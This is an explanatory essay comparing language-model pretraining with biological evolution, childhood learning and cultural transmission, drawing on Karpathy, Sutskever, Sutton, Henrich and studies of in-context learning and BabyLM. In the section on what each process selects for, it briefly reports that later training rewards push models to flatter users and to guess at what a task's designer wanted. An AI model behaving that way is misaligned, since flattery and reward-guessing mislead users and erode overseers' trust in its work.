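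According to Houghton, the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations. That takes about 20,000 organisms, compared with about a million possible settings. Learning helps because a guess takes far fewer resources than a new organism, and because it lets selection favor genes that are nearly right. It doesn't reduce the number of guesses, since the population may still have run up to 20 million learning trials. Hinton and Nowlan's version without learning never solved the problem. Even if an organism had all 20 right genes by luck, mating would usually break up the set in its offspring.

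About 45% of the genes are still "?" at the end. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few, since an organism can learn them in a handful of trials. But leaving nine switches to learning still noticeably reduces fitness, and Inman Harvey argued in 1993 that genetic drift, random change in gene frequencies, keeps so many "?" genes in the population.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is an extreme case because only one setting is useful. They acknowledge that learning's effect on evolution is of little interest when evolution can already progress through small improvements. In harder cases, the simulation suggests how abilities that ancestors had to learn could gradually become innate.

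### Inherited drives

Learning helps these organisms only because they can recognise the useful setting when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Reinforcement learning has the same requirement, since an animal needs an internal signal of when things have gone well.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, worked out what kind of reward an animal should inherit. They separate fitness, which corresponds to reproductive success, from reward, which the animal learns from during its life. For a given learner, the optimal reward function is

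r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a life spent learning from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness, and it doesn't have to resemble fitness.

In their first simulation, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step it is not hungry. Drinking does not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It clearly beat the best reward function based on hunger alone. Penalizing thirst too heavily also worked poorly, because the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

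Each agent had to learn which corners had food and water, since these changed from one life to the next. Water was always useful, so the inherited reward could include it.

In a second simulation, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for food had to start learning at that point. An inherited taste for play can therefore lead an animal to learn a skill long before the skill is useful.

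Singh and colleagues found these rewards by trying every option in a fixed set, which evolution does not do. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates evolution more closely. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function and learns from it, and its age and energy determine when it reproduces or dies. Positive rewards for food evolved from random starting values.

Hunger and thirst are easy for evolution to encode because the body can detect them directly. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever raised a harder case, people's concern for their standing with others. A genome could plausibly connect a pleasant smell to the neurons that signal reward, but the body has no sensor for social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many clues. Sutskever called it "really mysterious" how evolution encodes such high-level desires, especially as it seems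 to have done so quickly.

Sutskever suggested that the genome might make activity at a particular location in the brain rewarding, and that the relevant concept always develops there. He then rejected the idea because some people have half their brain removed in childhood, and the usual regions still develop in the half that remains.

Sutskever also described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. In Sutskever's interpretation, evolved emotions adjust a person's value function. He was recalling a single case he had read about, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

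### How much of the brain learns from scratch

Sutskever doubts that inherited knowledge explains why people learn so well in general. Our ancestors depended on vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have provided strong priors for both. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. Sutskever argues that if people also learn these quickly and reliably, they may have a better learning algorithm. But mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as the systems for number and geometry in Spelke's theory.

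AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, as Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains. The learning subsystem is mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Byrnes estimates that over 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, meaning its output is useless at first and improves only through learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and supplies reflexes and drives.

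Under this theory, the genome still specifies the learning algorithms and the large-scale wiring between regions, so the theory does not treat the brain as a blank slate. Byrnes and Zador can agree on most of what evolution supplies, but they differ on whether the connections inside the cortex and similar areas contain useful content before any learning.

Behaviour at birth cannot settle this, because the brainstem might produce it. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that makes them flee from a looming shape overhead. The structure of the cortex gives Byrnes some support, because it looks broadly similar from one area to another, as it would if one learning algorithm were handling different inputs. In people born blind, other senses take over areas that normally process vision. Recent atlases of brain cells also show the greatest variety of neuron types in the hypothalamus and brainstem,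 which fits the idea that the genome specifies those regions in the most detail.

A general learning algorithm can also produce behaviour that looks innate. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, researchers raised artificial fish in virtual tanks modelled on the tanks used for real fish. With only reinforcement learning and a reward for curiosity, the artificial fish came to prefer their own group. Real fish could learn this preference in the same way, though the experiment cannot show that they do.

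Experiments conflict on whether monkeys have an innate preference for faces. Zador cites evidence that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred them at first sight. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces had no such preference. These monkeys also lacked the areas of cortex that normally specialise in faces, which suggests the specialisation depends on experience.

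The strongest evidence against learning from scratch would be useful wiring in the cortex or hippocampus before any relevant experience. Two candidates are place cells that appear on a rat's first trip outside the nest and neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles before an animal's eyes first open. But the retina produces waves of activity before then, and the cortex may learn from those. If it does, evolution has supplied training data as well as a learning algorithm. Blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex, but that doesn't show that the cortex learns from them, because it might need the activity just to grow normally.

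## Pretraining compared with evolution

A new neural network has no ancestors, so its developers need another way to give it a useful starting state. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) argues that pretraining on internet text can provide one, and calls pretraining "our crappy evolution."

### Karpathy's argument

Karpathy was responding to Patel's interview with Sutton. People who hope for a single algorithm that learns everything from experience often cite animals as proof that one could exist. Karpathy doubts that animals prove this, because evolution has already encoded a good starting state in their DNA, as the newborn zebra shows.

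A large network also needs a good starting state, and setting its billions of weights takes a far richer signal than reward. Re-running evolution to find that state is impractical, but pretraining on internet text provides a correction at every token. Together, these corrections constrain the weights enough that reinforcement learning doesn't have to start from scratch.

Karpathy doesn't think this process produces anything like an animal. He calls language models ghosts, meaning imperfect replicas of people, distilled from human documents. Further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still be very useful. He drew the same contrast in a Sequoia Capital talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026).

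The analogy is therefore about what pretraining does. A difference between pretraining and evolution weakens the analogy only if it makes pretraining a worse starting point for later learning.

### Knowledge or a way of learning

Patel suggested to Karpathy that pretraining and evolution provide different things. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge, he argued, so evolution must give an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge during its life, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself.

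The contrast is overstated on the biological side, since a deer mouse inherits the plan of its burrow as well as an ability to learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that evolution passes on a good deal of knowledge, or the basis for it, in remarkably few bits.

Karpathy replied that pretraining does two separate things. The network picks up facts, and it develops internal circuits for recognising and continuing patterns, including the circuits behind in-context learning. Karpathy values the circuits more, and suspects that the facts hold models back by leading them to rely on memory. He would like researchers to find a way to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that can reason and solve problems.

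Karpathy's evidence came from using coding models while writing nanochat, a small clone of ChatGPT. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard tool that most code on the internet uses. He made this complaint in October 2025, but it was soon out of date. In February 2026, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents had basically started to work in December.

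*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic test. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that models could not have picked up in pretraining, such as the legal system of an invented country. In some, they altered real facts or definitions. Models had to use each document to solve problems. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Models often failed because they ignored what was in the document, as Karpathy's suspicion would predict. But Dou and colleagues also blame weak reasoning over long inputs and trouble following instructions, neither of which has to come from knowing too much.

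The low scores partly reflect strict marking. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's requirements, which number about 17 on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently, would solve about a quarter of the tasks. A follow-up, *CL-bench Life* (2026), used messy everyday material such as group chats, and the best model tested solved 19.3% of the tasks. Developers have released stronger models since both tests.

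### In-context learning as an inner loop

If pretraining produces a way of learning, in-context learning is the obvious candidate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes the model's training as two nested loops. The outer loop, pretraining, changes the weights over a huge number of texts. The inner loop, in-context learning, runs within a single text while the weights stay fixed.

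GPT-3 could often remove random symbols from a word, such as "h#o.u!se", after seeing a few examples in its prompt, each followed by the clean version. OpenAI had not set out to train this ability. Ordinary text is full of small repeated tasks, such as a list of words with their translations, and a network predicts the later entries better if it can work out the pattern from the earlier ones. Pretraining therefore favours weights that let the network learn from context.

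Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and the larger ones often benefited more from examples. On a set of questions about conversations, the largest model scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

Researchers have since identified some of the mechanisms behind in-context learning. Language models have attention layers, each containing several units called heads, which let each token draw information from earlier tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a report has mentioned "Dr Okafor" and the latest word is "Dr", an induction head raises the probability of "Okafor". Removing the most important induction heads makes in-context learning much worse. Other heads carry a compact representation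 of the whole task, such as "give the opposite". According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), larger models depend mainly on this second kind, and induction heads may be precursors to them during training.

Karpathy suggested to Patel that the inner loop may run a small version of gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training. Arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose the context gives two examples of a hidden rule, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and then asks about 4. A learner that assumes y = wx and starts with w = 0 makes errors of 3 and 6. Gradient descent changes w by a step size multiplied by the sum of each input times its error:

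w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3

The prediction for 4 is then 12. The learner can get the same answer without ever storing w, by weighting each earlier output by the product of its input and the new input:

0.2 × [(1 × 4) × 3 + (2 × 4) × 6] = 12

An attention layer does something very similar. It compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them, weighted by how well they match. *When Context Sticks* credits Johannes von Oswald and colleagues with showing that a single attention layer can be built to carry out such a step. This proves that the architecture can do it, but doesn't show how often language models do.

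Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse the two loops mathematically for a simplified network. In their account, pretraining selects a good general procedure for a mixture of tasks, and the examples in the context then narrow it to the right task. Uncertainty about the kind of task shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. If each example makes a wrong candidate four times less likely relative to the right one, five examples make it 1,024 times less likely.

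*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner loop can differ from the outer loop in how fast it learns, how it updates and what inductive biases it has. Patel sees a parallel with animals, since evolution shaped how the brain learns, but the brain does not learn by natural selection.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its context or recognised tasks from pretraining. Only learning new tasks would be much like an animal's learning. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) cites experiments in which models did nearly as well with randomly labelled examples as with correctly labelled ones. A model sorting film reviews into positive and negative may use the examples mainly to identify a task it can already do.

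That can't be the full explanation. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They used a coding model, GPT-5-Codex, to generate 100 rules for transforming eight-bit strings, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and checked the rules by hand. For each trial, they picked random DNA letters to stand for 0 and 1, gave Evo2 some examples of a rule and asked it to apply the rule to a new string. They gave Qwen3, a family of language models, the same problems written in random digits.

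Accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the number of examples. After 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got more than 40% right, and the largest Qwen3 model got nearly 35%. A baseline that always guessed the most common output in the examples did not improve with more of them, so the models must have learned something about the rules from the context. Evo2 had never seen human text, so training a large network to predict richly patterned data seems to be enough to produce an inner loop.

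The same experiment suggests that the inner loop works much better when the format and symbols are familiar. The largest Qwen3 model could copy a string correctly in only one trial out of eight. Yet Qwen3 models learn to copy easily when the examples use ordinary arrows and line breaks, and their scores on these problems rose sharply whenever the researchers wrote the problems with actual 0s and 1s. This is a difficulty for the cognitive core, because if a model's way of learning depends on what it knows, removing the knowledge could weaken the learning too.

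Smaller experiments show when prediction produces a general learner. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained networks to infer linear functions from examples. Networks trained on a narrow range of functions could infer new functions only within that range. Once the training functions passed a certain level of diversity, the networks learned a solution that worked for all linear functions.

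Too much training on too few tasks can instead cause stored knowledge to displace an ability to learn. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a simple learner trained on 16 regression tasks. It first learned the average task, then came close to a general solution, and finally memorised the 16 tasks. Memorising was the best strategy for the training objective, which never included an unfamiliar task. Internet text contains far more than 16 tasks, so the result may not carry over to language models.

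Even when the inner loop is general, what a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it as text. Within that limit, in-context learning is still hard to beat. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* measures whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only in-context learning ranked first of 12 systems, slightly ahead of the same model inside the coding tool Claude Code.

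### How much each can store

The human genome would fit in 750 megabytes. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, nearly 500 times as much, and a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes.

As Patel pointed out, though, a model's weights correspond to a brain, not a genome. Pretraining sets every connection directly, so it can store the capital of every country, which no genome does. It is also under much less of the pressure towards short, general rules that Zador attributes to the genomic bottleneck.

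Pretraining still forces the network to compress, because there is so much text. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per token. If each token provides about 3 bits, as Ord estimates for the later part of pretraining, the text contains about 40 times as much information as the weights can hold. The network therefore has to find regularities and discard most of the detail, and Karpathy calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the internet. But this 40-fold compression is far less than the 600,000-fold difference in size between a list of the brain's connections and the genome.

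The inner loop has far more storage per token. The same Llama model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context, which Patel put at 35 million times the space its weights have for each training token. Most of that space must hold the results of computation, since a single token carries only a few bits of new information. The extra storage helps explain why a model answers questions about a book chapter much better when the chapter is in its context.

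### What each process selects for

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, while pretraining favours weights that predict text. Neither process directly rewards intelligence or learning, but both can produce a learner because learning helps meet the objective. The difference between their objectives therefore does not by itself invalidate the analogy.

The difference between evolution and pretraining affects which abilities develop. Karpathy points out in *The space of minds* (November 2025) that an animal faces many different tasks and can die if it fails at any of them, while a language model that can't count the letters in a word suffers no such penalty. If a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it would raise the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss would fall by only about 0.000002. Pretraining therefore puts little pressure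 on a model to learn a rare skill, even one that is important in use. This is one reason language models have uneven abilities.

Later training adds other pressures that have little to do with staying alive. Karpathy lists rewards for completing tasks, which encourage a model to guess what the task's designer wanted, and selection for what users like, which encourages flattery.

### Copying and computation

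Evolution had no intelligent animal to copy, whereas pretraining starts with text written by people who already know how to speak, argue and write programs, and trains the network to produce the same tokens. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn this way. A young animal may watch its mother, but nothing puts its muscles through the correct movement. The closest case he could think of was an adult guiding a child's hand to use a spoon, and he doubted that even then the child's brain trains on the movement.

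Pretraining takes far less computation than evolution because it copies from human data. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation involved in evolution and in a human lifetime. For evolution, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm, performing about 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is on the order of 10^41 operations. For a lifetime, Cotra assumed a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, which gives a total of 10^24 operations.

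Developers usually estimate pretraining compute as six operations per weight per token. Breslow and colleagues used this formula for Qwen3-14B and the largest Evo2 model. The same formula gives the figure for GPT-3, and the research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI's Grok 4.

| Process | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| A human brain over 32 years | 10^24 |
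| Training Evo2, 40 billion weights (2025) | 2.25 × 10^24 |
| Training Qwen3-14B (2025) | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 |
| Evolution of animals with neurons | 10^41 |

Training even a mid-sized language model now takes more computation than Cotra estimates for a human lifetime. Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. These estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and the largest training runs of 2026 may well exceed Grok 4's, but neither would come close to closing that gap.

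Evolution also uses its computation very wastefully. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes a generation of animals that performs many billions of steps of learning and then dies, and what it learned is lost. Natural selection acts on the genome only through which animals reproduced. Pretraining corrects the weights after every few million tokens, and the corrections accumulate. Pope considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training for this reason. This difference mostly suits Karpathy's purposes, because a developer can reach a useful starting point without 10^41 operations. But there is also less need for pretraining to produce a good learner, because it can put knowledge straight into the weights, whereas evolution could influence what an adult animal knows almost entirely through how the animal develops and learns.

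### Sutskever on why people learn so well

Sutskever told Patel that pretraining has no real human counterpart, although it is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood. He thinks evolution may have an advantage over pretraining because it gives people a small amount of the most useful information possible.

For some skills, that information could explain why people learn faster than machines. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent vision before the first lesson. Sutskever remembers being keen on cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive. A five-year-old has spent most of their life at home and has seen little variety, so evolution probably provided much of that visual ability.

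Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain why people learn them so well, so Sutskever thinks people have a better general method of learning than models do. Models already outperform the average person in both subjects, but he says people are still better at learning them.

Sutskever compared two students to show what he thinks models lack: one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first. Part of what the second student has may be a reliable value function. A learner driver, for example, can tell immediately how badly they are driving, without waiting for a teacher's feedback or a crash.

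One weakness of this inference is that people invented mathematical notation and programming languages and kept the versions that others could learn, so a subject can suit the brain's inherited biases very well even if it is thousands of years younger than the brain. Sutskever also allows for a different explanation, that neurons do more computation than researchers think.

If he is right, that is a problem for Karpathy's analogy. People also inherit their method of learning, which would then be evolution's most valuable contribution, and Patel said that pretraining leaves it out.

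### What survives of the analogy

Pretraining most clearly supplies behaviour. A base model can already write a working program or make a sensible guess about which button to click, which gets reinforcement learning past the cold start. Pretraining does not supply motor skills like the zebra's, because text contains very little about which muscle to move when.

Pretraining gives a model biases about what to notice and how to interpret it, but these come from what people write about and how often. They help the model use a website with a "Renew" button, but they got in the way when Karpathy wanted his own routine instead of the usual one.

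Evolution gave animals drives, but pretraining does not give them to a model. A model can describe hunger or ambition in detail, but neither determines what counts as reward, so developers have to provide the reward. Sutskever thinks pretraining could perhaps produce something like the value function that emotions give people, but said this was "not 100% obvious".

Pretraining provides only part of the ability to learn. Prediction alone can produce in-context learning, which is a real inner loop, so Karpathy is right that pretraining provides more than facts. But in-context learning works best on familiar material and leaves the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, but engineers designed its procedure and chose the architecture, whereas evolution shaped the equivalent parts of an animal. Pretraining gives that procedure better starting weights but does not change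 the procedure itself.

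## Pretraining compared with a lifetime of learning and with culture

People learn things like vocabulary and bread recipes after birth, mostly from other people, so pretraining might have more in common with a childhood, or with culture, than with evolution. In 2023, *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentioned the argument that language-model training resembles evolution more than child development, but reported no known experiments that tested it. Small models trained on about as much language as a child encounters now provide part of an answer.

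### Training on as many words as a child hears

Children hear roughly 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most about 40 million by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total by age 13 at about 100 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) allows for as many as a billion. DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, ForkLog (2026) reports. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, which is 250,000 times the estimate of 100 million by age 13 and would take about three million years to hear at the same pace.

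BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a separate track for 10 million. One of its main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults score close to 90%.

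GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, the best results reported in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). No 2025 entry in the 100-million-word track matched its overall score, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. By September, the best English grammar score in that track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

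The models do much worse on some constructions that children master. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on child-sized data hardly beat chance on questions like this, and increasing the data from 10 million to 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues add that most of these models go through their data several times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

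Models trained on the language children hear barely develop knowledge of the world. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts of what children in 20 families heard, taken from videos recorded from the children's point of view. With all the families' data, about 2.8 million tokens, a small GPT-2 model scored 67% on a grammar test but only 50%, the same as guessing, on a test of whether everyday situations were plausible.

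These models also lack robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test them with instructions in the prompt, but found that the models were trained on too little data for this to work. They cite earlier research in which induction heads, the copying mechanism behind much in-context learning, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is around 20 to 40 times the number of words a child hears by age 13.

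Compared with childhood learning alone, pretraining is extremely inefficient. But a child starts with a brain already equipped to learn, whereas a network with random weights has to acquire that ability from the same text it learns grammar from. The results make more sense if pretraining also has to do part of what evolution did for the child. They don't show that grammar itself is innate, because children's advantage could come from a better general way of learning.

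Frank found a sign of such an advantage in records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The average estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At κ = 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 2,000. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can learn the name of a zoo animal in one afternoon.

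Frank also trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' values stayed close to 1. Children may speed up because their memory and processing mature, or because they use the words they know to work out new ones. The study relies on parents' reports and statistical fit, so it doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

### What a child's other senses add

Word counts leave out most of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, assuming that two million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second. That is about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large model at the time. Later versions of the estimate assume about a tenth of that data rate and a larger body of text, which makes the two totals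 roughly equal. Much of the visual data is also redundant, since a scene often changes little from one second to the next.

Vision can't fully explain children's efficiency, because blind children also learn to speak fluently. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who understood "look" as an instruction to explore with her hands, and who raised them when someone told her to look up. She still had touch, hearing and people who responded to her. In *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) stress that children learn language through interaction as well as through several senses.

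BabyLM has tried adding pictures and interaction, so far with little success. The only entry in the 2025 image track scored below both of the organisers' own models, though the organisers think the preprocessed images they supplied may have held entrants back. In the interaction track, the winning model wrote story endings and was trained by reinforcement learning on a larger language model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity. It did slightly better than the organisers' interactive model, but models trained on text without interaction generally did better still. This is weak evidence about children, since a score from another language model is a poor substitute for a parent giving a child what it asked for.

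### Henrich's seal hunt

Some of what people learn would take far more than one lifetime to work out. Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), using Arctic winter seal hunting as an example. The hunter has to find a seal's breathing hole in the ice, smell it to check that a seal still uses it, and feel its shape with a curved piece of antler. The hunter then covers the hole with snow, leaves a small gap with a bit of down over it, and waits. When the down moves, the hunter drives in a harpoon without seeing the seal. The harpoon needs a detachable head on a line, made with materials from other animals that are also hard to hunt. In the 1840s, all 129 men of Sir John Franklin's expedition died after ice trapped their ships in a region where Inuit families made a living.

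Rough arithmetic shows why intelligence alone wouldn't have saved them. If a hunt had ten steps with five plausible ways to do each, there would be 5^10, or nearly 10 million, procedures. Trying one a day would take almost 27,000 years. A hunter who has copied a working procedure can then improve it by trial and error, changing one step at a time, and there are only 40 such changes to try.

Henrich's example of bitter cassava shows that trial and error can also mislead. The root contains compounds that release cyanide, and some Amazonian peoples remove them through a process of scraping, grating, washing and boiling that takes several days. Boiling alone gets rid of the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so it seems to be enough, but the remaining cyanide can take years to do visible harm. Someone learning only from results would probably drop the steps that matter, while someone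 who faithfully copied their elders would be safe without knowing why.

Patel raised the seal hunt with Sutton, who agreed with Henrich's account but called culture "a small thing on top" of trial-and-error and prediction learning. Sutton thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that no squirrel can make semiconductors. Both could be right, since a modest addition to an animal's way of learning can have enormous effects once thousands of generations build on one another's results. But a developer who wants a machine to make semiconductors needs those results as well as an animal's way of learning.

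### Language models as a cultural technology

Pretraining gives a machine a large share of what people have written down, so culture is in some ways the closest of the three comparisons. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans go further in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, sums up what many buyers and sellers know, although the price doesn't understand anything. They think it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents in the making.

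Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, had developed part of this view in *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), which distinguishes transmission from truth-seeking. Transmission passes ideas on faithfully, whether or not they are true, while truth-seeking tests ideas against the world and revises them. A culture needs both, since copying would be useless if nobody discovered anything worth copying.

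They tested this distinction with household objects. In one problem, people had to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and could choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is more obviously associated with the sleeve, but the pot would work. In the imitation version, participants instead had to choose the object that goes best with the sleeve, and the correct answer was the lid.

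| Participants | Chose the associated object (imitation) | Chose the useful object (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 children aged three to seven | 88% | 85% |
| 30 adults | 85% | 96% |

Yiu and colleagues gave the same questions to several language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. The models were almost as good as people at picking the associated object but much worse at picking the useful one. The researchers suggested that learning from large amounts of text might not be enough for this kind of innovation.

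Later evidence counts against that suggestion. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) used newly written problems of the same type, such as choosing something to dig a hole with when there is no spade. GPT-3.5 again did much worse than people, but GPT-4o did about as well as people when the model reasoned step by step. Text evidently contains enough about the weight, shape and stiffness of everyday objects for a model that has never dug a hole to choose sensibly, though choosing an object is much easier than using it.

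In a second experiment, models could rely less on existing culture. Children played with a virtual machine, called a blicket detector, that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes one right block is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several language models, which struggled to infer how the machine worked.

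Later models have a more specific weakness. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that in *Language agents mirror human causal reasoning biases* (2025), language-model agents reliably found rules where any one block was enough to activate the machine, but failed when it needed a combination. Adults have the same bias, while young children are more open-minded. Models may well have inherited the bias from training on adults' writing. In the 2025 research, having the model list possible rules and eliminate those that conflicted with the results greatly reduced the bias.

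The cultural-technology view fits a base model better than one trained with reinforcement learning. A model that writes a program and learns from whether the tests pass gets evidence that nobody transmitted to it. Yiu and colleagues define innovation as new knowledge gained through contact with a changing world, and that definition doesn't rule out innovation by a system that starts as a cultural technology.

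### Whether children and animals imitate

Sutton's more fundamental objection to Patel was that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He said that psychologists have identified basic processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, and that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. Patel thought it was obvious that children copy the people around them, beginning with the shape of their mother's mouth.

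The evidence on newborns has shifted towards Sutton's view. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongue or opened their mouth. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and showed them 11 gestures and events. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often when they saw something else as when they saw an adult do it. Meltzoff and others disputed that analysis. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jacqueline Davis and colleagues found an imitation effect on average, but its size depended heavily on which research group ran the study. Susan Jones tested infants from 6 to 20 months old and found no reliable copying at six months, and infants began to copy most of the actions only in their second year.

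Toddlers do copy. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light by pressing it with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their foreheads. When her hands were busy holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the rest used their hands. The infants seem to have considered why she used her forehead.

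Slightly older children copy even when there is no visible reason to. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in a lower opening to get the reward. With an opaque box, both species copied both actions. When a transparent box let them see that the first action was pointless, the chimpanzees mostly dropped it, but the children kept doing it.

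This habit, called over-imitation, is sensible when preparing cassava, even though it looks foolish with a transparent box. In *Imitation and innovation*, Legare and Nielsen (2015) treat such faithful copying as specific to humans and note that researchers have linked it to the build-up of culture over generations.

Copying from others isn't unique to humans. A young male zebra finch learns his song from an adult, usually his father, and if he grows up without hearing an adult's song, he sings an abnormal one. He memorises the adult's song, babbles, and adjusts his own sounds until they match. A bird that goes deaf before he has practised never learns to reproduce the song, even if he has already memorised it. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues played distorted sounds to singing finches so that the birds seemed to hear themselves make mistakes. Dopamine neurons fired less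 after a distorted note and more when an expected distortion didn't come, a pattern much like the prediction errors in temporal-difference learning.

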